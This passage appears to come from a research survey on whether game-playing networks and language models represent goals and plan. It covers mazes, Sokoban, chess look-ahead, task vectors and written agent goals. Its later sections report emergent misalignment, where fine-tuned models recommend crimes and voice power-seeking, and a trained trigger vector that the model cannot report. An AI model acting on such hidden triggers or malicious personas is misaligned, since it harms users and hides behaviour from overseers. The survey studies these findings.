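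The edit worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese to a square drew the mouse there more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

### Has anyone found the mouse's goal?

The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations encode where the cheese is, like the location state in the mouse that only ever seeks cheese. Their effects also resemble those of a belief. In one published example, the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the top right, and the mouse ignored the supposed cheese, just as it often ignores real cheese in such places.

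Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. This is easier to explain if the vector represents the presence of cheese, which the network has already registered, than if it represents how strongly the network is drawn to cheese.

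The researchers made a second vector using a version of the maze that extended further up at the top right, and this vector drew the mouse towards that corner. When they added it while subtracting the cheese vector, both effects occurred. This is the closest the study comes to changing the network's priorities. But because the researchers made each vector by altering the maze, both may work by changing what the network registers about its surroundings, so neither clearly passes the independence test. As with the imaginary cheese-only mouse, editing the location channels can't show whether the tendency to approach cheese is a stored goal or a reflex.

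The study doesn't rule out hidden planning either. When the edit succeeds, the mouse gets round walls on the way to an empty location, so later layers must relate that location to the maze's layout. They could do this without comparing courses of action. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares, and a network could find it by repeatedly blocking off dead ends until only that route remained. It could instead follow each passage in turn to see where it leads. Mini and colleagues looked for representations of the cheese, not of possible routes, so their results are consistent with either method.

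### Reading a plan off a Sokoban board

Researchers have looked for plans directly in the Sokoban network. Its design comes from Guez and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that such networks behave as if they plan. The network has three layers with memory and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move. Training rewards it for getting four boxes onto four targets.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe could output up, down, left, right or never. The correct outputs depend on what the network does later, so an accurate probe is predicting the network's own moves.

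The probes were very simple. The version the researchers mostly used received only the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square in question, and had 160 adjustable numbers. It still did far better than a similar probe that received the board itself. Also giving it the activations for neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plans for a square at that square. When the researchers drew each of the probe's answers as an arrow, the arrows mostly formed paths that led boxes to targets.

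These paths change before the player moves. In one level, the network started with an obvious but blocked route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. In 1,000 games, the researchers also made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks, as they should if the network was improving its plan and would later follow it.

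To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route, though each set contained only 25 original levels, with their rotations and reflections making up the rest. As a control, they repeated the edits with patterns of similar size from untrained, random probes.

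| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns, used as a control, succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in most conditions. Their results varied widely between probes, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. Perhaps any large enough disturbance along the short route can stop the network from taking it. The trained probes still did much better than the random ones, except when the researchers edited a box's route in the first layer, where they did only modestly better.

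### Harder levels and a pacing player

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and tested it on standard levels that greedy play can't solve. Their probe for boxes predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Interventions were less reliable here than on the handmade levels. Attempts to change a box's direction worked 49.3 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5 per cent of cases, leaving out moves that would obviously get the box stuck. For the player's own direction, the figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

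Edits often failed when they would have pushed a box against a wall from which it could never reach its target. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. The intervention changed the route temporarily, but the network still behaved as though it was trying to get the boxes onto the targets.

They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points but gives the network three more ticks, and training had apparently taught the network to delay so that it had more time to plan. The accuracy of the plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other games. When the researchers gave the network six steps to run before it could move, about three-quarters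 of the early circles disappeared. They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and standing still replaced much of the circling.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches in the full sense of generating several plans, evaluating each one and choosing the best. They looked for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one. They reported low confidence in this conclusion, which conflicted with Bush and colleagues' view that the network evaluates its plans.

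### How the Sokoban network plans

Later work on the mechanism does much to settle the disagreement. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels represent the plan, so it can be read without probes. A "push right" channel, for example, is active at the squares where a box will move right. Of 96 channels, they identified 59 that hold paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from previous steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the path channels.

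In a simplified example, a box is on the first square of a row and its target is on the fifth, so the player has to push the box right from squares one, two, three and four. The network builds this path from both ends. It activates the "push right" channel at square one, because the box is there, and at square four, because the target is next to it. Fixed patterns of weights then extend the path forwards from square one to square two and backwards from square four to square three, which joins the two halves.

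If square three has a wall, the network puts a negative value there instead. The same weights that extend a path also spread this negative value back along it, so the activations at squares two and one fade. Another route, perhaps through the row below, can then replace the blocked one, which is a kind of backtracking.

When two routes remain, they compete. In one test level, a box could take two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. At the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, so the slightly stronger one soon shuts off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

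This is planning because the network compares routes by where they lead before it moves. The weights that extend a path encode part of a model of the game, since they place the box where a push would move it. A path's strength depends on whether it connects with a target or runs into an obstacle, so the same activations describe a route and help to score it. That may be why the earlier search found no separate score.

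The scoring is crude, however, because the activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer, even though training penalizes every step. The network usually takes short routes only because their two halves meet sooner, and the researchers used this quirk to make it take a longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal reasoning is strong, and they found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately. The evidence that the network represents a goal is weaker. Some channels represent where the targets are, but that is information about the board. The network pushes boxes towards targets because its weights start paths at the targets, and those weights may be more like the thermostat's built-in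 switching rule than its dial.

The network has no separate planner either. The channels that hold the plan also help to score it and choose between alternatives, although a distinct set of channels turns the plan into the next move. As far as these experiments show, the planning channels only plan how to get boxes onto targets. An engineer could test how much the planner depends on this goal by changing the weights so that paths start from some other object. If the network then delivered boxes to that object just as skilfully, its planner would be more reusable than anyone has yet shown.

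### Looking ahead in chess

Like MuZero, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network that suggests moves with an external search that compares them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers, yet plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It was trained to match the moves that a search had favoured, so it is an amortised optimiser. The researchers tested whether it had also learned to look ahead by itself.

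The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, then gives checkmate with a rook on the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about the rook move before it plays the knight move.

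The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly so that the correct move looked worse, then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the tenth-layer activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

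They also traced how the information travels. Networks of this kind have attention heads, which pass information from one position to another. One head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting only that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's 4,095 other connections to zero had much less effect. A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a similar probe on a network with random weights.

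This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move, but not yet evidence of planning, because Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also chose difficult puzzles, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied later moves and alternative lines of play, though again only in puzzles. He found signs that the network takes account of the fifth move and, weakly, of the seventh. To study the alternatives, he collected 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to begin either of two good lines. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it was weighing the two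 lines against each other. But Cruz says he can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned to recognise two promising patterns of pieces and favour the stronger, without working through either line.

### Finding the right move and playing another

The network may not play the best move even when its look-ahead finds it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle or late layer but not after the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and about half of those checkmates came on the player's second turn.

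Look-ahead seems to work normally in these puzzles. Information about the third move is still present and affects the odds of the first, and the connection in the twelfth layer still matters. The network can also play the rest of the winning line if someone makes the first move for it. But in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet, safe move instead.

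Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers have a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they calculated a direction in the activations that would make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and shifted a late layer's activations in that direction. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more and fail 129 it had solved before. Shifts in random directions helped much less. The researchers haven't worked out how the network implements the preference, so it could be a represented aim of staying safe or a collection of cautious habits.

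The network also estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. A planner that used this estimate to look one move ahead would have rejected the network's choice. The output that picks moves doesn't use this estimate, although both outputs draw on the same layers. When the researchers restored the external search and gave it enough time, the engine recovered the forgotten solutions.

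A researcher who finds look-ahead in a network can't assume that it determines what the network does. Other influences may outweigh it, just as a person may work out that a sacrifice wins but be too afraid to play it.

### Which tests do the networks pass?

The maze studies tested the network's representation of the cheese's location. The Sokoban and chess studies mostly tested representations of the network's own future moves, so their positive results show that a plan or a foreseen move affects behaviour, but not that a goal does.

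| | Maze network | Sokoban network | Leela's network, without external search |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tested | Location of the cheese | Future moves of player and boxes | Future moves in a line of play |
| Reading | Pass, by looking at the channels | Pass, with probes and then single channels | Pass: 92% for where the third move lands |
| Removal | Pass in part: subtracting the cheese vector reduces cheese-seeking | Pass: erasing the path channels' memory sharply cuts the share of levels solved | Pass in some puzzles: cutting one connection is enough |
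| Transfer | Pass in part: 40% of moves change, against 11% | Main tests added patterns instead of copying states | Pass in part: copied activations make the right move less likely |
| Retargeting | Partial, and weaker than moving the cheese | Works for routes, not shown for goals | Not shown for goals, though steering reduces caution |
| Reuse | Partial: worse in large mazes and far from the corner route | Pass for routes, less reliably on hard levels | Not shown for goals, though one steering direction works in many puzzles |
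| Independence of goal and information | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Planning found? | Not tested | Yes | Look-ahead, with some evidence of comparing lines |
| Separate planner? | None identified | No: the same channels hold, score and help to choose routes | None identified inside the network, but the full engine has an external search |

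## Do language models contain goals that steer them?

Nobody told the three game-playing networks what to aim for, so any goals they have must come from training. A language model can also get a goal from its prompt, much as the steering robot gets one from the label "room 12". If the prompt pairs a few English words with their opposites, the model will usually give the opposite of the next word. If the prompt pairs the same words with their French translations, the model translates the next word instead. Its weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must be in its activations. A goal might also be in the weights, in a plan for words the model hasn't written yet, or in a text it reads before every action.

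### A task in a single vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it produces a list of activations, called a vector, for every token. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether one such vector could hold a whole task. They gave a model a prompt like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and copied the vector for the last arrow from a middle layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's vector with the copy. Without the examples, the model still tended to answer with a colour. Across 18 tasks, models with a copied vector kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, they kept only 10 to 20 per cent.

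The copied vector can also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to pick the last item in a list but the vector came from prompts about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78 per cent of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the task to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples so the examples no longer showed a rule. Then they restored one head's usual output at a time and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they added the average outputs of the ten most influential heads and called the result a function vector.

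Adding this vector when GPT-J saw a single word and no examples raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. For the larger Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The tests included only questions that the models could answer after ten examples, so GPT-J with the vector was a little over half as accurate as it was with the examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. In the prompt "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means", the vector for opposites raised the share of correct opposites from 0.3 to 67.7 per cent.

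The function vector does not do the task by itself. It has much less effect in late layers, which suggests that later parts of the network have to respond to it. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference in a computer program, which identifies a procedure for the program to run. Like the steering robot's label, the vector has different effects in different situations. For example, the vector for opposites leads to "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big". In both the robot and the language model, a built-in response is enough, and nothing has to compare options.

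But these tasks take one step, so the experiments can't block one route and test whether the model would find another way to the same result. The vector may not even represent a rule. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the model might be continuing a pattern from a kind of average example, without representing the aim of giving opposites.

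### What later studies corrected

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and causes and effects, from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. The aim, such as giving opposites, was the same in both formats, so the vectors don't seem to represent only the aim.

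They also looked for heads whose outputs stayed similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They added up these heads' outputs to get what they call a concept vector. To compare the two kinds of vector, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty →". Without intervention, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The table shows which token gained most when they added a vector for opposites.

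| Format of the examples behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions made the model start a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector had a more consistent effect, but concept vectors generally steer less strongly than function vectors when the formats match, and they do very little when the prompt contains no examples. The two kinds of vector also come from different attention heads. In all four models, none of the five heads with the largest effect on the answers were among the five that represented the relation most consistently.

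A probe could therefore find a clean representation of "opposite" in heads that contribute little to the model's answers. The heads that contribute most represent a narrower task, such as "give the opposite in French". A narrow goal can still be a goal, just as a robot's label could specify both a room and the lift to use. But an edit that works in one format may fail in another, so function vectors do less well on the reuse test than the 2023 results suggested.

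In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) could decode from tokens throughout the prompt which task a Gemma 3 model was doing. But copying a token's vector reliably transferred the task only at certain places, chiefly the colon just before an answer. They call the task information that persists across the prompt inert. Evidently, a network's activations can contain information about a task without that information being in a form that makes the network do it.

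Some tasks didn't fit into one vector. When the model had to count the colours or fruits in a list of three words, a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may need the model to keep track of a changing total, and that copying in a single state may not start that process. They also found that tasks with several parts had more distributed representations. Most of the evidence for task vectors still comes from short answers, and *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports only preliminary experiments with longer ones.

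Written instructions may not produce the same vector as examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the two and found no common task representation, although the mechanisms partly overlapped. Deleting the vector that examples produce might therefore leave a model able to follow a written instruction to do the same task.

### When training adds a constant

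A task vector depends on the prompt and disappears when the prompt changes, whereas a goal stored in the weights would remain. Researchers can look for such a goal by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow set of examples and studying what changes.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on scenarios with a risky and a safe option. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. They trained one version to always choose the risky option and another to always choose the safe one, without labeling the options as risky or safe. Afterwards the models could describe themselves as risky or safe, though they had not been trained to do so.

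They recorded what these additions contributed at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The contributions nearly always lay along the same line. In effect, fine-tuning had changed the layer's output from h to roughly h + cv, where v is a fixed direction and c is its strength. The researchers then trained a single vector, without LoRA, to add to the original model. This vector did at least as well as LoRA on the test of self-description.

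Even though v is constant, it could be a goal, depending on how the rest of the network responds to it. A goal should lead to different actions in different situations, and a constant can do that. A thermostat's setting stays the same while the boiler goes on and off.

One experiment shows how a constant can have varied effects. The researchers trained a vector to make the model choose riskily only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. They always added the vector at the last token, whether the trigger was there or not, and the model still responded correctly to new examples of the same kind. They suggest that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger, which happens to carry information that favours risk. (The model couldn't report that it had such a trigger, with the vector or with LoRA.)

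However, the thermostat stops the boiler once the room reaches its target temperature, and nobody has shown anything similar in this model. The vector for safe choices seems to tilt each decision towards caution, but there is no sign that the network compares its total risk with a desired level. The tokens closest to that vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in other languages, but also "clarinet". A tendency towards caution would explain these results as well as a goal would.

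The same method works for facts. In another task, the model learned which real city a codename such as "City 12345" stood for by training on the city's distances and directions from other places. The researchers added a vector only at the codename, which gave the model the information it needed to answer questions about the city. That information is closer to a belief than a goal, so finding that fine-tuning acts like an added vector doesn't show whether a model has acquired a goal or a belief.

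### Villains in the training data

A stronger candidate for a stored goal comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on bad advice about a single subject could have the same effect. They trained a version of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active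 each became after fine-tuning and tested the top 1,000.

Ten features had the strongest control over the malicious answers. The most powerful was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions' activations suppressed them. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, which also brings out those characters' other traits.

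In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four openly available models. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17 and 35 per cent of answers misaligned, as judged by another language model. In a version of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned only on harmless answers, strengthening one feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned. Only about a fifth of the features they had picked out as promising had such an effect. They also tried features chosen at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most, and these almost never produced coherent misaligned answers.

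These features influence what a model writes on many subjects, so they are more than habits tied to one kind of question. Many of the features that worked also produced answers in which the model sought power and control and treated ethical limits as obstacles. This resembles a goal, but the evidence consists mostly of answers to questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a model could express ambition in its answers without pursuing power. To show a goal of gaining power, researchers would need to let the model take a series of actions, block its first route to power, and see whether it finds another.

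The answers also vary in ways that a single goal of doing harm would not explain. In OpenAI's work, the toxic persona increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each produced a different answer to the same prompt: a demand for worship, strict rules about how men and women should behave, and a call to mass action.

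Ryle's account of vanity fits these results better. Like vanity, a persona has no single typical behaviour, and people recognise it from what it leads to in many situations. Ryle thought that such a trait was only a disposition, whereas the steering experiments identify an inner state that helps to produce the behaviour. The experiments count against the view that describing a model's character merely summarises its answers, but they don't show that the state represents an outcome.

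A further experiment separates the persona from the habit that fine-tuning taught. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its malicious answers. A similar number of examples of good health advice had the same effect, but the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

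Researchers can also steer a model with a feature that fine-tuning didn't rely on. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at making Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 misaligned were not the ones that reliably repaired the models after fine-tuning. A feature that can cause a behaviour may not be what normally causes it, as the idle activation in the imaginary mouse's network illustrated.

### A rhyme before the line

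To write a rhyme, a language model has to reach a particular kind of ending. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined a model's internal activity as it wrote rhyming couplets. They found that the model represented a candidate for the last word of the second line before writing any of that line. When they replaced the candidate with another word, the model wrote a different line.

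Suppose the first line ends in "night" and the active candidate is "light". The model might write "She crossed the field without a light". If researchers replace "light" with "white", it might write "The frozen field was smooth and white". This result is more like retargeting than the experiments with single-word answers were, because the candidate represents an outcome several words away, and replacing it also changes the words that lead up to it.

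A simpler explanation is that an active word makes related words more probable at every step. If "white" is active, the model would be more likely to write "frozen" and eventually "white", without arranging the line around that ending. Researchers could test this with an ending word that has no close associates, or one that needs an unusual sentence to introduce it. If the model still wrote a sensible line of the right length, association alone would be a poor explanation.

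Arghal and colleagues cite the rhyming study among evidence that language models plan ahead. To meet the definition of planning used for the delivery robots, a model that chooses an ending first would also have to compare possible endings, or the lines leading to them, by how well they would turn out. A poet who takes the first rhyme that comes to mind and writes towards it has a goal for the line but hasn't compared any plans.

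### A goal written down

Developers often build agents whose goal is stored between steps only as readable text in a file. A program puts this text into a language model's prompt, along with a description of the situation and perhaps a record of earlier steps. The model writes an action, the program carries it out, and the cycle repeats with an updated prompt.

A goal of this kind needs a reader, which is the language model itself. This closely resembles Fodor's little man with his library of instructions, with a neural network in place of the man. Fodor couldn't say how his reader worked, but an engineer can list every multiplication and addition the network performs. The network doesn't use further instructions to multiply, so the regress ends as it did for the thermostat's circuit. This doesn't mean anyone understands how the network gets from "reach the exit" to "turn left". The model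 turns the text into activations, which raise the same questions as task vectors.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning is planning if it compares courses of action by their predicted results and the comparison affects the choice. For instance, a model in a maze might write that going up leads to a dead end after two squares while going right reaches the exit in nine. If it writes only that it will go right because the exit is on the right, it hasn't compared anything. Even a written comparison might not affect the choice, because the network could have selected a move beforehand and then produced reasoning to match. Researchers could test this by swapping the two predictions in the written reasoning, leaving the maze as it is, and seeing whether the model goes up.

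A language model that plans for a goal given in text meets most of the conditions for a separate planner. It is distinct from the text, and it can plan for many other goals if someone changes the text. However, the same network usually writes the reasoning and then chooses the action, so planning is a separate stage but not a separate part. A developer could separate the parts by having one model write a route and a second model issue the moves while seeing only the next step of the route.

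### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid

In their maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a written goal of this kind by prompting it to reach a square marked G in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model received a complete map of the grid, with its own position marked A. It wrote some reasoning, then chose to move up, down, left or right. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops.

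The model did worse on harder grids, with 97.3 per cent of its moves lying on a shortest route in the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent in the largest. The researchers then reflected and rotated the grids, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected its performance. A network that had only learned to go right, like the one in the coin game, would have failed many of these tests.

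In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasteful moves were towards the key. Where two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in about two-thirds of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training on text about games, where keys usually help, competes with the goal in the prompt.

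The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations to classify each square as a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. On 11-by-11 grids, a simple linear probe got only 39 per cent of squares right, while a more flexible one got about 76 per cent. The decoded maps showed walls poorly, but on average they placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

If the model acts on an imperfect map, some of its mistakes should be good moves on that map. The researchers compared each move with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map.

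| Density of walls | Best moves on the real grid | Best moves on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best moves on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze without loops) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column suggests that many errors come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. But some of the matches must be luck. On an open floor with the goal above and to the right, up and right are both best moves, so a random move has an even chance of matching. The figure for mazes, where only one move is best at each square, is more informative and much lower. Comparing the model's mistakes with maps decoded from other grids would show how many match by chance.

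The decoded map also fit the model's moves less well than the real grid at nearly every density. Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they had reduced each blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps fit the moves better than the real grid. But a move is more likely to fit one of several maps than a single map, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

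To look for plans, researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't guess later moves from earlier ones. The decoder read the model's activations from either just before the model began to reason or just after it finished. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases before reasoning, and in fewer after.

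Random guesses would get one move right 25 per cent of the time and five in a row about 0.1 per cent of the time. Those rates are easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares. The change during the reasoning is more interesting, because the next move became easier to decode while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The reasoning seems to turn information about the whole grid into a decision about the next step.

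Decoding a map or a plan doesn't show that the model uses it. One experiment tested this by copying activations from one run into another, using two grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that the right moves differed. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, but copying all layers at once always did. In 144 control runs where both grids called for the same move, the model's choice stayed the same, so copying alone didn't disrupt it.

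Copying every layer's activations for the tokens that describe the grid is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid to read. The resulting change in its moves is reassuring but gives little evidence about where any map or goal is. The experiment also changed only the position of the agent or of G. Every prompt included the aim of reaching G, just as the tendency to approach cheese was present in every maze that Mini and colleagues used. Researchers could test the aim by keeping the grid fixed, telling the model in one prompt to reach G and in another to stay as far from it as possible, and looking for an internal state that encodes the difference.

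The written reasoning also had limits. When Arghal and colleagues hid distant parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps unnecessarily and moved towards dead ends they had already seen. They focused on the next step and made little use of what they had already tried. More recent models may do better, but a model can evidently have its goal in view and write out reasons for each move while planning only a short way ahead.

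### Desires and wellbeing

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents with written goals and memories can have desires, and may therefore have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. The written goal represents an outcome and combines with written information about the world to produce actions that tend to bring that outcome about, which is roughly what both representational and dispositional theories of desire require. Some philosophers hold that getting what you desire is good for you. If so, an agent might benefit from fulfilling its written goal.

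An obvious objection is that nothing can go well or badly for a system without conscious experience, and a goal in a text file is no evidence of experience. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) accept that desires help determine whether something can be harmed but say that more may be required, such as consciousness. Someone who thinks that satisfying a desire is good in itself can reject the objection, and studying the agent won't settle this disagreement about wellbeing.

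It is also unclear whose desire the text records. A courier with a list of deliveries is acting on the customers' wishes and may not care whether the parcels arrive. The courier follows the list because of other desires, such as wanting to be paid. A language agent may act on the text only because training made the model follow instructions. Someone who thinks the agent has desires could reply that people also get many of their goals from others, and that those goals can still become their own.

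Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world by the standards of several leading theories. But desires also require dispositions to act, and they doubt that the evidence yet shows whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. Experiments can address this question. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

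GPT-OSS-20B's detours towards useless keys don't show that the model had no desire to reach G, since people with a clear aim get distracted too. A better test would be to say in the prompt that picking up a key ends the run in failure. If the model still went for the key when it had an open route to G, the written goal would poorly explain its behaviour.
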